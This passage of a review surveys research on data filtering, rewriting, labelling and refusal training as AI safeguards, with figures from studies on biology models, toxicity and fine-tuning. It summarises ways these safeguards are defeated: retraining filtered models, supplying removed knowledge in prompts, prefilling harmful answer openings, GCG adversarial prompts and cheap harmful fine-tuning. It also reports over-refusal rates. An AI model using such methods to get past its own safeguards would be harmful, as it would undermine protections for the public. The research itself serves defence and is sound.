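### Is the data the real obstacle?

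O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. Anyone with the equipment and skill to retrain a model for 100 steps can easily continue for a few thousand more. They argue that the obstacle is getting good retraining data. Their own attack used a ready-made collection. Since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, they think an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. Truly hazardous material should be even harder to assemble than the fairly harmless proxy they used.

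The protein study largely avoids that obstacle because nearly all the relevant sequences are in public databases, labelled with the virus they come from. Maiwald and colleagues therefore left the cost of finding data out of their estimate, though they say this may not be reasonable for other kinds of model. Wei, Siegel and Henderson explain in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that filtering is nevertheless a common safeguard for open biological models such as Evo 2, a DNA model that anyone can download and modify.

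For language models, the strength of the argument depends on where the knowledge comes from. An attacker can search the web for anything a filter removed from a web corpus. Unpublished information is harder to get, but it would mostly be missing from the model even without a filter. The argument is strongest for knowledge that is public but scattered across many documents that only an expert would recognise as relevant, though such an expert may not need the model's help. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that nobody knows how good a retraining collection has to be. A small or messy one might be nearly as effective as an expensive one.

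Maiwald and colleagues retrained a filtered 3-billion-parameter model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, all of which the filter would have allowed. Its score on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63 per cent of the gap to the original unfiltered model. On a second set of viral tests, the retraining closed 33 per cent of the gap. The model had learned to predict the effects of mutations in general, and some of that skill carried over to viruses. An unfiltered model retrained on the same data still scored 0.091 higher than the retrained filtered model. Even so, the partial recovery suggests that keeping viral data away from attackers would not fully protect a filtered model.

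Controlling access to data can still help. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families from the training data, their models got worse mainly on those families. The models did not generalise easily from one kind of virus to another, so an attacker would probably need data on the specific family they were interested in. If the most dangerous sequences were hard to obtain, filtering them out of training data would offer more lasting protection.

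### Information in the prompt

An attacker may not need to retrain the model. Filtering changes what is stored in a model's parameters, but a transformer also uses the text in its prompt. It learns to do this from ordinary material such as news reports, instructions and conversations, which a biology filter does not remove. If a prompt contains a passage on a forbidden subject, a filtered model can read it like any other passage.

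O'Brien and colleagues measured this with 1,000 new questions, which Claude wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who had the abstract. The model saw only the question in the closed-book version, and saw the abstract too in the open-book version. The filtered models did well on the open-book version, as did the unfiltered one. An AI agent with a search tool could find such passages itself.

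Circuit breaking worked better here because it disrupts the processing of text on the subject. Models with this safeguard often failed to answer even when the prompt included the abstract. The two defences therefore complement each other, and models with both were also more resistant to prompts containing worked examples and to direct tampering with their internal activations. But every combination failed when O'Brien and colleagues retrained the model and then gave it the abstract. This is probably because retraining undoes the circuit breaking, and the abstract then supplies what the filter removed.

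O'Brien and colleagues argue that when a search tool can find the information, the model adds little, because a person could use the same tool without it. This is convincing if the attacker lacks only an answer that appears in a single abstract, but less so if they need help finding dozens of papers, reconciling them and working out why an experiment went wrong. A capable agent could save a non-expert a lot of time on such work, even if the agent began with no knowledge of the subject. None of these experiments measured how well a filtered model does this work.

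The same property can be useful to the developer of a closed model. The company could sell a filtered model to everyone and connect it to a database of sensitive biology only for vetted customers, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest. It could also monitor what the model looks up. Similarly, Rathi and Radford point out that a model that reasons step by step writes far more about a dangerous subject when it has to work it out from scratch, which gives monitoring software more to detect.

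### What legitimate users lose

People who work on vaccines, hospital infections or laboratory safety need much of the knowledge that a biology filter removes. Filtering makes the model less useful mainly to them, and this loss hardly shows in average scores across many subjects.

Glarou and Jaggi's results give an idea of how much filtering aimed at medicine affects other subjects. They compared their largest filtered models with an unfiltered one by measuring the loss on correct answers to exam questions, which is higher when a model assigns those answers a lower probability. Document filtering raised the loss by 1.27 on medicine, 0.44 on biology and 0.03 on general subjects. Token filtering, at a setting that removed a similar share of the text, raised it by 3.04 on medicine and 1.01 on biology. In both cases, the increase on biology was about a third of the increase on medicine. With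 the extra steps that raise the loss on removed documents, the increases were 4.09 on medicine and 0.59 on biology, so that method was more selective as well as harder to undo.

Filtering need not damage neighbouring subjects. The protein models' loss on non-viral proteins hardly changed, probably because viral and non-viral sequences are easier to tell apart than medicine and biology, and because the models learn little about one from the other. O'Brien and colleagues replaced part of the removed text with documents that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of science in the training data roughly the same. Chen and colleagues found that chemistry and biology suffered first when they filtered too aggressively, but saw no significant decline at the threshold they chose.

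A developer could also train two models, a filtered one for the public and a complete one for approved users. Rathi and Radford propose making the complete model by training the filtered one on the removed text, which would take far less compute than training a second model from scratch. This would be practical for two versions, but less so for a company that wants to give one customer a model with virology knowledge and another a model with cybersecurity knowledge.

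Roland and colleagues designed a method for that case. They add a small group of extra neurons, called a module, to every layer of the network for each sensitive subject. Training on a virology paper always updates the virology module but updates the shared parameters only some of the time, so most of what the model learns about virology ends up in the module. The developer can then delete the module before release, or keep it for approved users. With four modules, one training run gives 16 versions of the model, since each module can be kept or deleted. In tests with models of 800 million parameters, deleting a module worked about as well as never training on the subject, and was about as hard to reverse with a small amount of retraining.

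Another advantage of deleting modules is that it removes more knowledge than filtering when the labels are incomplete. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of their training data, so a filter would miss many of the sensitive documents. They scored each model by the fraction of the unfiltered model's training needed to reach the same loss, so a score of 1 means nothing was removed. On the forbidden subjects, the filtered model scored 0.85 and the model with deleted modules scored 0.60. The researchers think that once a module has specialised in a subject, it also absorbs much of what the model learns from unlabelled text on that subject.

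Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, calls filtering "a blunt instrument" in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* because each filtered model has one fixed set of abilities. It has not used the modules in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will. It also warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method, including modules and filters, to separate cleanly.

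### From small models to the most capable ones

All the detailed public evidence comes from models that are tiny by commercial standards. O'Brien and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter models were trained on 550 billion tokens, while the largest K2-Horizon model had over 15 trillion in pretraining alone. O'Brien and colleagues say their models were not competitive even with other open models of the same size. The models were not trained as assistants, could not use images, and were tested on factual questions that required no planning or troubleshooting. Rathi and Radford chose to study medicine because they could not afford models large enough to show any dangerous ability.

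In three studies, filtering removed more from larger models, which partly answers this objection. But the largest models studied had 5 billion parameters, and Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at that size. Their retraining test also used the same 500,000 tokens for every model size, so the attack was smaller relative to the original training of larger models. This helps explain why larger models seemed more resistant.

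Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few documents that slip through the filter, or from a few examples in its prompt. It might also deduce some of the missing facts from the science it was allowed to learn. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), Casper, O'Brien and colleagues leave open whether dangerous abilities can emerge this way from harmless text that passes a filter, and whether models that learn more from each document will need more thorough filters. They conclude from the research so far that filtering is durable when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, but less durable when it removes a niche topic. That would make sense if the rest of the field teaches much of the topic anyway. This finding is a problem for developers who hope to remove only the most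 dangerous part of biology and keep the rest.

Kyle O'Brien, the lead author of the 2025 study, has warned against relying too much on its results. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a series of online posts, he worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time but fail as models improve. He wants developers of open-weight models to invest in ways of stopping a model from reasoning about dangerous material in its prompt. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also recommends combining filtering with other safeguards, although it counts filtering among the most durable defences.

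Only the large companies could determine how well filtering works at full scale. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for the 2025 study, said in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that they "could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it". Little is public about filtering in large commercial models, but Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's gpt-oss as a case where researchers found it ineffective. They suggest that success may depend on details of how a developer builds the filter. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether this filter failed because it was too weak or because the model was too capable.

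## Does removing toxic or harmful text make a model behave better?

Filtering training data worked for biology, and removing rude text in the same way makes a base model, meaning one straight from pretraining, less toxic. The results are much less favourable for models that have also been through post-training, which are the ones most people use. Some filtered models were easier to push into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones, and adding rewritten or labelled text helped more than removing text did.

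### Early experiments

Researchers usually measure toxicity with an automatic classifier that scores text for rudeness, insults and threats. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) took 100,000 sentences from the web, cut each in half and gave the first half to language models as a prompt. They generated 25 continuations per prompt and scored them with Perspective API, a widely used commercial classifier. GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 88 per cent of the toxic prompts and 48 per cent of the harmless ones.

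Gehman and colleagues then trained GPT-2 further on non-toxic web pages, which lowered the figure for harmless prompts from 48 to 23 per cent. Blocking a list of swear words lowered it only to 43 per cent. The clean data helped, but GPT-2 had already learned from its original, uncleaned corpus.

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues pretrained models with 1.5 billion parameters for *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), after removing documents that Perspective API scored above a chosen toxicity threshold. These models generated less toxic text, but they were also worse at answering questions and recognising toxic text. Filtering out low-quality text instead improved performance on most tasks but made the output more toxic. One reason is that toxic text is often well written. Books, for example, were the most toxic source in one of the two corpora and also among the best in quality.

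Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tried to keep the useful part of toxic text by labelling it. They used a classifier to score every sentence in the training data, then put a marker meaning "good" or "bad" in front of each one. The model learned what kind of text follows each marker, so the researchers started each prompt with the "good" marker to get polite output. The model's text had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained normally, and the two models scored about the same on general language tests.

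The filtered model in this experiment was the second least toxic, after the labelled one. Both were also fairly resistant when another language model searched over ten rounds for prompts that would provoke offensive replies, although their toxicity scores kept rising with no sign of levelling off. The models had only 124 million parameters.

Labels worked much better when the model saw them throughout training. Korbak and colleagues also trained some models normally at first and introduced the labels only for the last half or last tenth of training. These models remained more toxic. Gehman and colleagues had tried something similar with GPT-2, and their labels lowered the figure for harmless prompts only from 48 to 44 per cent.

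### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether toxic training data might make it easier to reduce a model's toxicity afterwards. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of filtered web text and added posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive content. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0 to 25 per cent, in steps of 5, while the amount of clean text stayed the same.

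They detoxified the models mainly by steering, which changes a model's activations as it generates text. They first found the directions in the activations that best separated toxic from harmless text. They then pushed the activations away from toxicity in 30 of the model's attention heads, the parts of a transformer that draw on earlier tokens. The table compares the model trained without 4chan text and the one trained with 10 per cent. The toxicity scores run from 0 to 100 and come from two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. The last column gives the loss on ordinary web text, which shows how much steering damaged the model's general performance.

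| 4chan share | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| 0% | Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| 0% | Medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| 0% | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% | Medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% | Strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

The 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model before steering but less toxic after it. However, the same steering strength raised the 4chan model's loss more, so it is fairer to compare rows with a similar loss. On ToxiGen the 4chan model still has a clear advantage, since with weak steering it was less toxic than the clean model with strong steering, and its loss was lower. On RealToxicityPrompts the advantage is small. With medium steering the 4chan model scored 14.28 at a loss of 2.85, and with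 strong steering the clean model scored 13.33 at 2.88. The lowest toxicity scores came with a rise in loss from 2.62 to 3.23, which means that the typical probability the model gives to the right token fell from 7.3 to 4.0 per cent.

Adding toxic data made the steered models less toxic until it reached 10 per cent of the training data. Above that share, they became more toxic again, though still less so than the steered clean model. Li and colleagues say developers would have to find the best share for their own models by experiment.

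The same pattern appeared after ordinary post-training, but its size depended on the method. After preference training, the clean model scored 29.67 on RealToxicityPrompts and the model trained on data containing 10 per cent 4chan text scored 13.02. After supervised fine-tuning, the scores were much closer, at 28.00 and 25.78.

The researchers also attacked the models with GCG, a program that searches for strings of text that make a model comply with harmful requests. It succeeded on 80 per cent of requests against the clean model and 82 per cent against the 4chan model. Strong steering lowered these figures to 46 and 38.5 per cent. With only 200 requests, the 7.5-point gap between the two steered models could be due to chance.

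### Why rare features are harder to steer

Li and colleagues explain these results by the way a network stores what it has learned. Many researchers think that a model represents a feature, such as toxicity, as a direction in the space of its activations. A model has to represent more features than this space has dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles, and some must overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a feature as its largest overlap with any other:

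E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|

Here v_i is the direction of feature i, with length 1. An entanglement of 0 means the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it lies along the same line as another. Steering damages the model by also moving the activations along harmless features. If toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with a harmless feature, pushing the activations one unit away from toxicity also shifts them 0.8 units along that feature.

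For N features in M dimensions, a result known as the Welch bound gives a minimum for the most entangled feature:

largest E_i ≥ √[(N − M) / ((N − 1) × M)]

With 12 features in 4 dimensions, this is √(8/44) = √0.182 = 0.43. Even the best arrangement has at least that much overlap somewhere.

Li and colleagues tested the idea on a tiny transformer with 4 dimensions, trained on sequences from three simple random processes with four states each, which gave 12 features. They made one process rarer than the other two in the training data and trained the model ten times on each mixture. The common features had an average entanglement of about 0.8. The rare features were more entangled, but came closer to that average as they added more data from the rare process.

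By analogy, filtering out toxic text makes toxicity a rare feature, so the model stores it in a direction that overlaps heavily with other features. This would explain why the clean model was harder to steer. But the researchers measured this overlap only in the tiny model. In the 1-billion-parameter models, they trained simple classifiers to detect toxicity from the activations of each attention head. These classifiers were slightly more accurate on average in a model trained with 4chan text, and more heads reached high accuracy, which matters because steering uses the most accurate heads. This result fits the explanation but doesn't test it directly. The explanation also doesn't show why the benefit shrank above 10 per cent.

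### Rewriting harmful text

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared filtering out harmful text with several ways of turning it into useful training material, using models with 1.7 billion parameters. Two classifiers scored each web document for harm from 0 (safe) to 5, and the researchers used the higher score so that they would miss fewer harmful documents.

A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, then produced the rewritten pages and refusal dialogues that Sam and colleagues later reused. It rewrote documents with scores of 1 to 3. For instance, it turned a web page with a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. It made the refusal dialogues from documents with scores of 4 and 5. The researchers also had it turn these dialogues into articles on the ethics of the subject, which they call moral education. They inserted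 the harmfulness tag at 5 per cent of positions in unsafe text.

All the models then went through the same post-training, which included examples of refusal, and afterwards they all refused most harmful requests. Maini and colleagues next trained each model briefly on school mathematics problems, because even harmless retraining is known to weaken refusals, and measured how often the model then complied with harmful requests.

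| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only documents with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten documents | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, plus harmfulness tags | 8.4% |

Filtering alone made the model 5 points worse. In Maini and colleagues' figures, adding rewritten documents then improved it by 10.2 points, refusals by 8.5 and moral education by 5.1, although they credit moral education with the largest gain. The order of the steps could matter, since each was tested only on top of the previous ones.

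The method in the last row changes both the training data and how the model generates text. At each step, the software drafts several continuations, discards the half most likely to be followed by the harmfulness tag, and continues with the rest. When the researchers used the tags only in post-training, the attack success rate was about 30 per cent. The tags worked far better in pretraining, as did Korbak and colleagues' markers.

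In 2026, Sam and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the first, ran the closest thing to a replication. They used the same data and model size to study when to introduce the safety material. Before any post-training, the model that saw only safe documents throughout was the least safe of those they compared, but all the others had received rewritten text and refusals at some stage. The experiment confirms that filtering alone is worse than filtering plus these additions, but it can't confirm that filtering is worse than doing nothing because it had no unfiltered model.

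Their results also suggest that rewriting preserves knowledge that a filter would remove. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, the model trained with safety material from the beginning scored 12.7 per cent, and the safe-only model scored 6.0. But a model that received the material only after 60 per cent of training scored 5.8, so the higher score seems to require a lot of that material.

Another approach is to rewrite only the toxic passages. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) describes a method in which a language model finds these passages and replaces them with milder wording that keeps the meaning. Training GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, on the rewritten corpus lowered the probability of toxic output from 0.42 to 0.18. Gehman and colleagues got a similar drop in 2020 by training on non-toxic pages, though the two tests may not be directly comparable.

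### Labels that a prompt cannot override

An ordinary label has a weakness that goes back to how a language model predicts text. Suppose f stands for the kind of text the model is reading, such as polite or abusive. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, write the model's prediction as

p(next token | context) = Σ p(next token | context, f) × p(f | context)

where the sum runs over the possible values of f. The model has to guess f from the context, and users write most of the context. A few abusive sentences in a prompt can therefore make abusive text seem the likeliest continuation. A marker at the start of the prompt helps, but the model reads it through the same channel as everything else, so later text can outweigh it. Li and colleagues found that labels of this kind worked unevenly. In their tests, a sentence before each training document that described it as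 toxic or non-toxic lowered the ToxiGen score from 41.40 to 18.99, but the RealToxicityPrompts score only from 31.15 to 30.09.

Castillo and colleagues supply the label through a second network in their 3-billion-parameter model. This network reads a list of features that should be present in or absent from the next stretch of text. The part of the model that generates text can read from this network but can't change it. A vocabulary of 844 groups of features, found with a sparse autoencoder, replaces the two labels that Korbak and colleagues used, so developers don't have to decide before training which behaviours they will want to control. If nobody sets the features, the model predicts them.

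This model kept to its settings under adversarial prompts that defeated both written instructions and steering in comparable open models. A smaller 400-million-parameter version did better than a conventional model of the same size trained the same way, so the design is more likely to be responsible. But the method protects only a model's operator from its users, because anyone who downloads the model can set the features to whatever they like.

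### Testing the difference between knowledge and propensity

Maini and colleagues and Li and colleagues drew much the same lesson from their experiments, that a model must be trained on some bad text to learn to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that this is true of propensities but not of precise knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues attacked two post-trained models from *Safety Pretraining*, one trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text and the other on unfiltered data. They first used a few-shot prompt, which shows the model several examples of compliance with harmful requests before making a new one. The filtered model was substantially more vulnerable to this attack. They also retrained the models on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers, which the filtered model resisted only slightly better. Circuit breaking protected both models. They warn that models this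 small may be a poor guide to large ones.

These results fit the hypothesis, as does the rise from 38.8 to 43.8 per cent. But they are not independent, since they all come from one family of 1.7-billion-parameter models.

Other results contradict the hypothesis if it means that filtering can't change a propensity at all. Longpre and colleagues got less toxic models by filtering, and so did Korbak and colleagues, whose filtered model also withstood adversarial prompts better than an unfiltered one. Li and colleagues' base models became steadily more toxic as the share of 4chan text in the training data rose from 0 to 20 per cent. Filtering therefore reduces toxic behaviour in a base model, but it is unclear whether that improvement survives post-training and deliberate attacks.

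The hypothesis might be better stated in terms of how much information it takes to restore what the filter removed. A few examples can show a model that it should comply or be rude, but they can't supply thousands of facts about viruses. On this view, giving a few-shot prompt to a model filtered for harmful text is like giving a biology paper to a model filtered for biology. In both cases the attacker puts missing material back, but the material needed to restore a propensity fits in a short prompt. This would also explain why a few thousand training examples were enough to undo the filtering of harmful text.

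It doesn't explain why filtering would make a model worse than no filtering. Filtering may remove knowledge that good behaviour depends on. Longpre and colleagues' filtered models were worse at recognising toxicity, and Li and colleagues' models got better at it when trained on more 4chan text. A model that can't tell which requests are harmful may learn to refuse only the ones that resemble its post-training examples. In that case, the filter would remove knowledge, as the hypothesis predicts, but make behaviour worse.

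In 2026, Rathi and Radford found that they could still align models on medicine after filtering medical text out of pretraining, so a model doesn't seem to need much knowledge of a subject to learn how to respond to it. Sam and colleagues found the same year that their models' internal activations separated safe from harmful text most cleanly when the safety material came at the start of training. Yet with ordinary text generation, the safest models before training on mathematics were those that got this material later, so recognising harm may be necessary for refusing but isn't enough.

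The comparison between biology and toxicity also has several confounds. The filtered models that did worse under attack were about a quarter the size of the biology models and, unlike them, had learned to refuse during post-training. The strictest filter in *Safety Pretraining* kept only documents that scored 0, so it removed even mildly sensitive material on many subjects instead of one. The measurements also differed, since multiple-choice questions tested knowledge and a language model judged compliance.

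A cleaner test, which none of these studies ran, would train models of the same size on the same corpus, with a narrow subject removed for some and a narrow kind of behaviour removed for others, and then give them all the same post-training and attacks. For now, the evidence that adding text is a good way to change behaviour is stronger than the evidence that removing text is a poor one. Every kind of added text in *Safety Pretraining* lowered the attack success rate, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports better behaviour from adding synthetic text about AI systems, with no obvious need for a filter.

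## Can curated data teach a model to refuse, and does the refusal last?

The most direct way to add good behaviour to training data is to include examples of refusal. Developers do this mainly in post-training, using harmful requests paired with responses that decline them. Supervised fine-tuning on these pairs makes the model more likely to decline those requests, as well as others that were not in the data. A few hundred pairs can be enough to teach a model to refuse, but this behaviour is easily lost, sometimes by accident.

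### How many examples it takes

In 2023, many openly available chat models had learned to follow instructions from data with hardly any refusals in it. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) tested how much safety data such a model needs. The researchers took 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers from a chatbot. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to turn each question into an instruction, such as "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house", and to write safe responses, mostly refusals. They then mixed between 100 and 2,000 of these pairs into 20,000 ordinary examples from Alpaca, a popular collection of instructions and machine-written responses, and trained three open models on the result.

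Without any safety pairs, Meta's LLaMA 7B gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Adding 100 pairs made its responses less harmful. Adding 500 to 1,000, or 2.4 to 4.8 per cent of the training examples, made them much less harmful without lowering its scores on general tests. Olmo 3's share of safety examples, 4 per cent, is in the same range.

The wording of the requests mattered too. Models trained on the original questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on the reworded ones. Even the model trained without safety pairs tended to reject hateful claims when asked for its opinion, but it argued for them when told to.

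With 2,000 pairs, the model refused more than half of 50 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?". The questions came from a test designed to catch such refusals, so the rate in ordinary use would probably be much lower.

One remedy for excessive refusal is to add harmless requests that look harmful to the training data, with helpful answers. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes excessive refusal to prompts that resemble attempts to trick the model, such as role play, but ask for nothing dangerous. Its method trains the model on its own helpful answers to such prompts. An 8-billion-parameter model refused these prompts 17.5 per cent of the time, so the researchers sampled four responses to each and kept the prompt if at least one was not a refusal. That kept 91 per cent of the prompts. If every prompt had been equally likely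 to be refused, it would have kept 99.9 per cent (1 − 0.175⁴), so the model must refuse some harmless prompts nearly every time. The method discards these prompts, although they are the ones the model most needs to learn from.

### Refusals only a few words deep

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that refusal training mostly changes how a response begins. Llama-2-7B-Chat, for example, opened 96.1 per cent of its responses to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of the model, which had no refusal training, gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the requests. When the researchers started its responses with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1 per cent. The base model had presumably learned from ordinary text that instructions rarely follow such an opening.

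Training can therefore prevent a harmful response by changing little more than its first few tokens. The probability of a harmful response h to a request x is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest:

p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(h₂, …, h_T | x, h₁)

A model that almost never begins a harmful answer will almost never give one, even if it would always continue once it had begun. Training on ordinary safety data does little to lower the chance that it would continue. People who write example refusals don't start them with half of a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal is never penalised for what it would have written after a different opening.

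An attacker who can write the start of the response bypasses the first factor. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful responses to 42.1 per cent of requests when the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, and to 57.0 per cent when the first 40 were.

Qi and colleagues tried to fix this by changing the training data. They trained the model on 256 examples in which a harmful response breaks off after up to 100 tokens and turns into a refusal, together with the model's own answers to harmless requests. The two success rates fell to 2.8 and 4.5 per cent. On one test, the success rate of GCG, the program that searches for adversarial prompts, fell from 65.6 to 19.0 per cent.

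The order of the data can also help safety training affect more than the opening of a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes preference training in stages of difficulty, which suppressed the 20th to 100th tokens of unsafe responses 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training did.

### How harmless training erodes refusal

Many companies fine-tune a finished chat model on their own data to adapt it to a product. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that this can weaken refusals even when the data is harmless. They fine-tuned two chat models for one pass through Alpaca or Dolly, a similar dataset. The table shows how many of 330 harmful requests led to a response with the worst harm rating. The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own standing instructions to the model.

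| Model | Fine-tuning data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Deliberate attacks work much faster. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, made GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with almost any request. Mixing refusals into the new data helped only partly. Adding 250 safety examples to the Alpaca dataset lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 31.8 to 21.8 per cent, and adding 1,000 lowered it only to 22.1.

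In 2023, Qi and colleagues could only suggest why fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusal. A model might forget its safety training, or learning to be helpful might compete with that training. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, tested whether models forget which requests are harmful. They fine-tuned eight chat models on five harmless datasets, producing 138 versions. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of them.

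Training on general instructions weakened refusal the most. After training on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct began planning a bank robbery when asked to help with one. When trained instead on 1,600 school mathematics problems, it still refused. Mathematics problems weakened refusal in only one of the eight models, and medical exam questions weakened it in none.

Cao and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in each original model. They then applied the probes unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probes separated the two kinds as well as before in all 138 models, including one that complied with 91.7 per cent of harmful requests. At the last token before the response, however, the separation shrank to a median of 38 per cent of its original size in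 the models with weakened refusals, compared with 87 per cent in the other models.

So the models still encode which requests are harmful but are less likely to refuse them. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, reached the same conclusion with a different measure, and *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) also places the damage on the output side of the model. However, a probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it, and the change just before the response may accompany the loss of refusals without causing it.

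These probes may also help explain excessive refusal. In the original models, the probe just before the response flagged 47 to 83 per cent of harmless prompts written to look harmful, while the probe at the end of the request flagged only 1 to 6 per cent. A prompt's appearance seems to affect a model's inclination to refuse more than it affects the model's reading of the request. But the probe at the end of the request was no better as a filter, because it missed 49 to 73 per cent of harmful requests from unfamiliar sources.

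### Finding the examples that do the damage

If a few harmless-looking examples cause most of the erosion, a developer could remove them before fine-tuning. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for them by comparing gradients, the directions in which examples push the parameters. They gave each example z the score

score(z) = g(z) · g_harm − g(z) · g_safe

Here g(z) is the gradient of the example z, g_harm is the average gradient of ten harmful answers, and g_safe is the average gradient of safe responses to the same requests. A high score means a training step on z would make harmful answers more likely relative to refusals.

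The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples from Alpaca. With random examples, the model fully complied with 13.0 per cent of harmful requests. With the highest-scoring ones, it complied with 66.5 per cent, about the same as after training on 100 openly harmful examples (65.8 per cent). With the lowest-scoring ones, it complied with 3.8 per cent. Examples selected with this model also weakened refusals in other models.

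Ordinary safety filters miss such examples because they contain nothing offensive. Several newer methods therefore assess an example by its effect on the model. Zhang and colleagues measure how far an example moves the model's activations in the direction that separates compliance from refusal. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) ranks examples by whether the model represents them more like unsafe responses or more like safe ones.

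Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, applied gradient screening to a full post-training dataset, the 939,343 examples of Tulu 3. They compressed the gradients and computed them only for the model's last four layers, so the job took about an hour on eight high-end graphics processors. They then removed the 20 per cent of examples, almost 190,000, whose gradients were closest to those of unsafe responses. The success rate of GCG attacks on models trained on the rest fell by up to 22 per cent, a modest gain for discarding so much data. This was better than removing examples that a language model judged unsafe, and the models' general abilities mostly held up or improved.

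Studies largely disagree on what the damaging examples look like. He and colleagues found mostly lists, bullet points and mathematics. Zhang and colleagues point to open-ended questions with long answers, while Reddy and colleagues found failed attempts to use software tools, arithmetic word problems and plain coding tasks. Cao and colleagues found that mathematics was mostly harmless. The studies used different models and training settings, which could explain some of the disagreement.

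Results also vary by chance. When Cao and colleagues repeated the same fine-tuning with a different random seed, compliance with harmful requests typically changed by 5 percentage points and sometimes by as much as 26. A filter that appears to reduce compliance by a few points in a single run may therefore have had no effect.

### When to add safety data

*Safety Pretraining* suggests that refusals learned during pretraining might last longer than those added at the end. To test timing, Sam and colleagues compared models that got the safety material after 0, 20 or 60 per cent of pretraining with one that saw only safe documents throughout.

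All four models then went through the same post-training, which included refusals, and one pass of training on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The researchers measured attack success rates at each stage, both with ordinary text generation and with the method that discards drafts likely to lead to the harmfulness tag. The table shows which starting model had the lowest rates.

| Stage or attack | Ordinary generation | Discarding tagged drafts |
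|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After post-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After training on mathematics | about 20% | 0% |
| GCG prompts | no clear difference | 20% or 60% |

It makes sense that starting from the beginning helps when the software uses tags, because the model gets more practice at predicting them. More surprisingly, in ordinary generation the model that started at 20 per cent was safer than the one that started at 0, even though it saw less safety material. The amount of safety material alone can't explain the differences. Sam and colleagues speculate that a model needs a general grasp of language first, and that safety lessons before then teach it only shallow rules.

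They sampled repeatedly from the models when measuring ordinary generation but apparently did not repeat the pretraining, so small gaps between neighbouring start times could be due to chance. Training on mathematics may also be a mild test, since it weakened most of the larger models only slightly in the experiments by Cao and colleagues. A model that still refuses after training on GSM8K could stop refusing after training on Alpaca.

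Starting early did not make the models overcautious. With ordinary generation, models that started at 0 or 20 per cent answered slightly more harmless requests than the others. When the software discarded tagged drafts, models that started early refused somewhat more harmless requests, but their remaining answers were more often helpful.

### Teaching a model to check its own text

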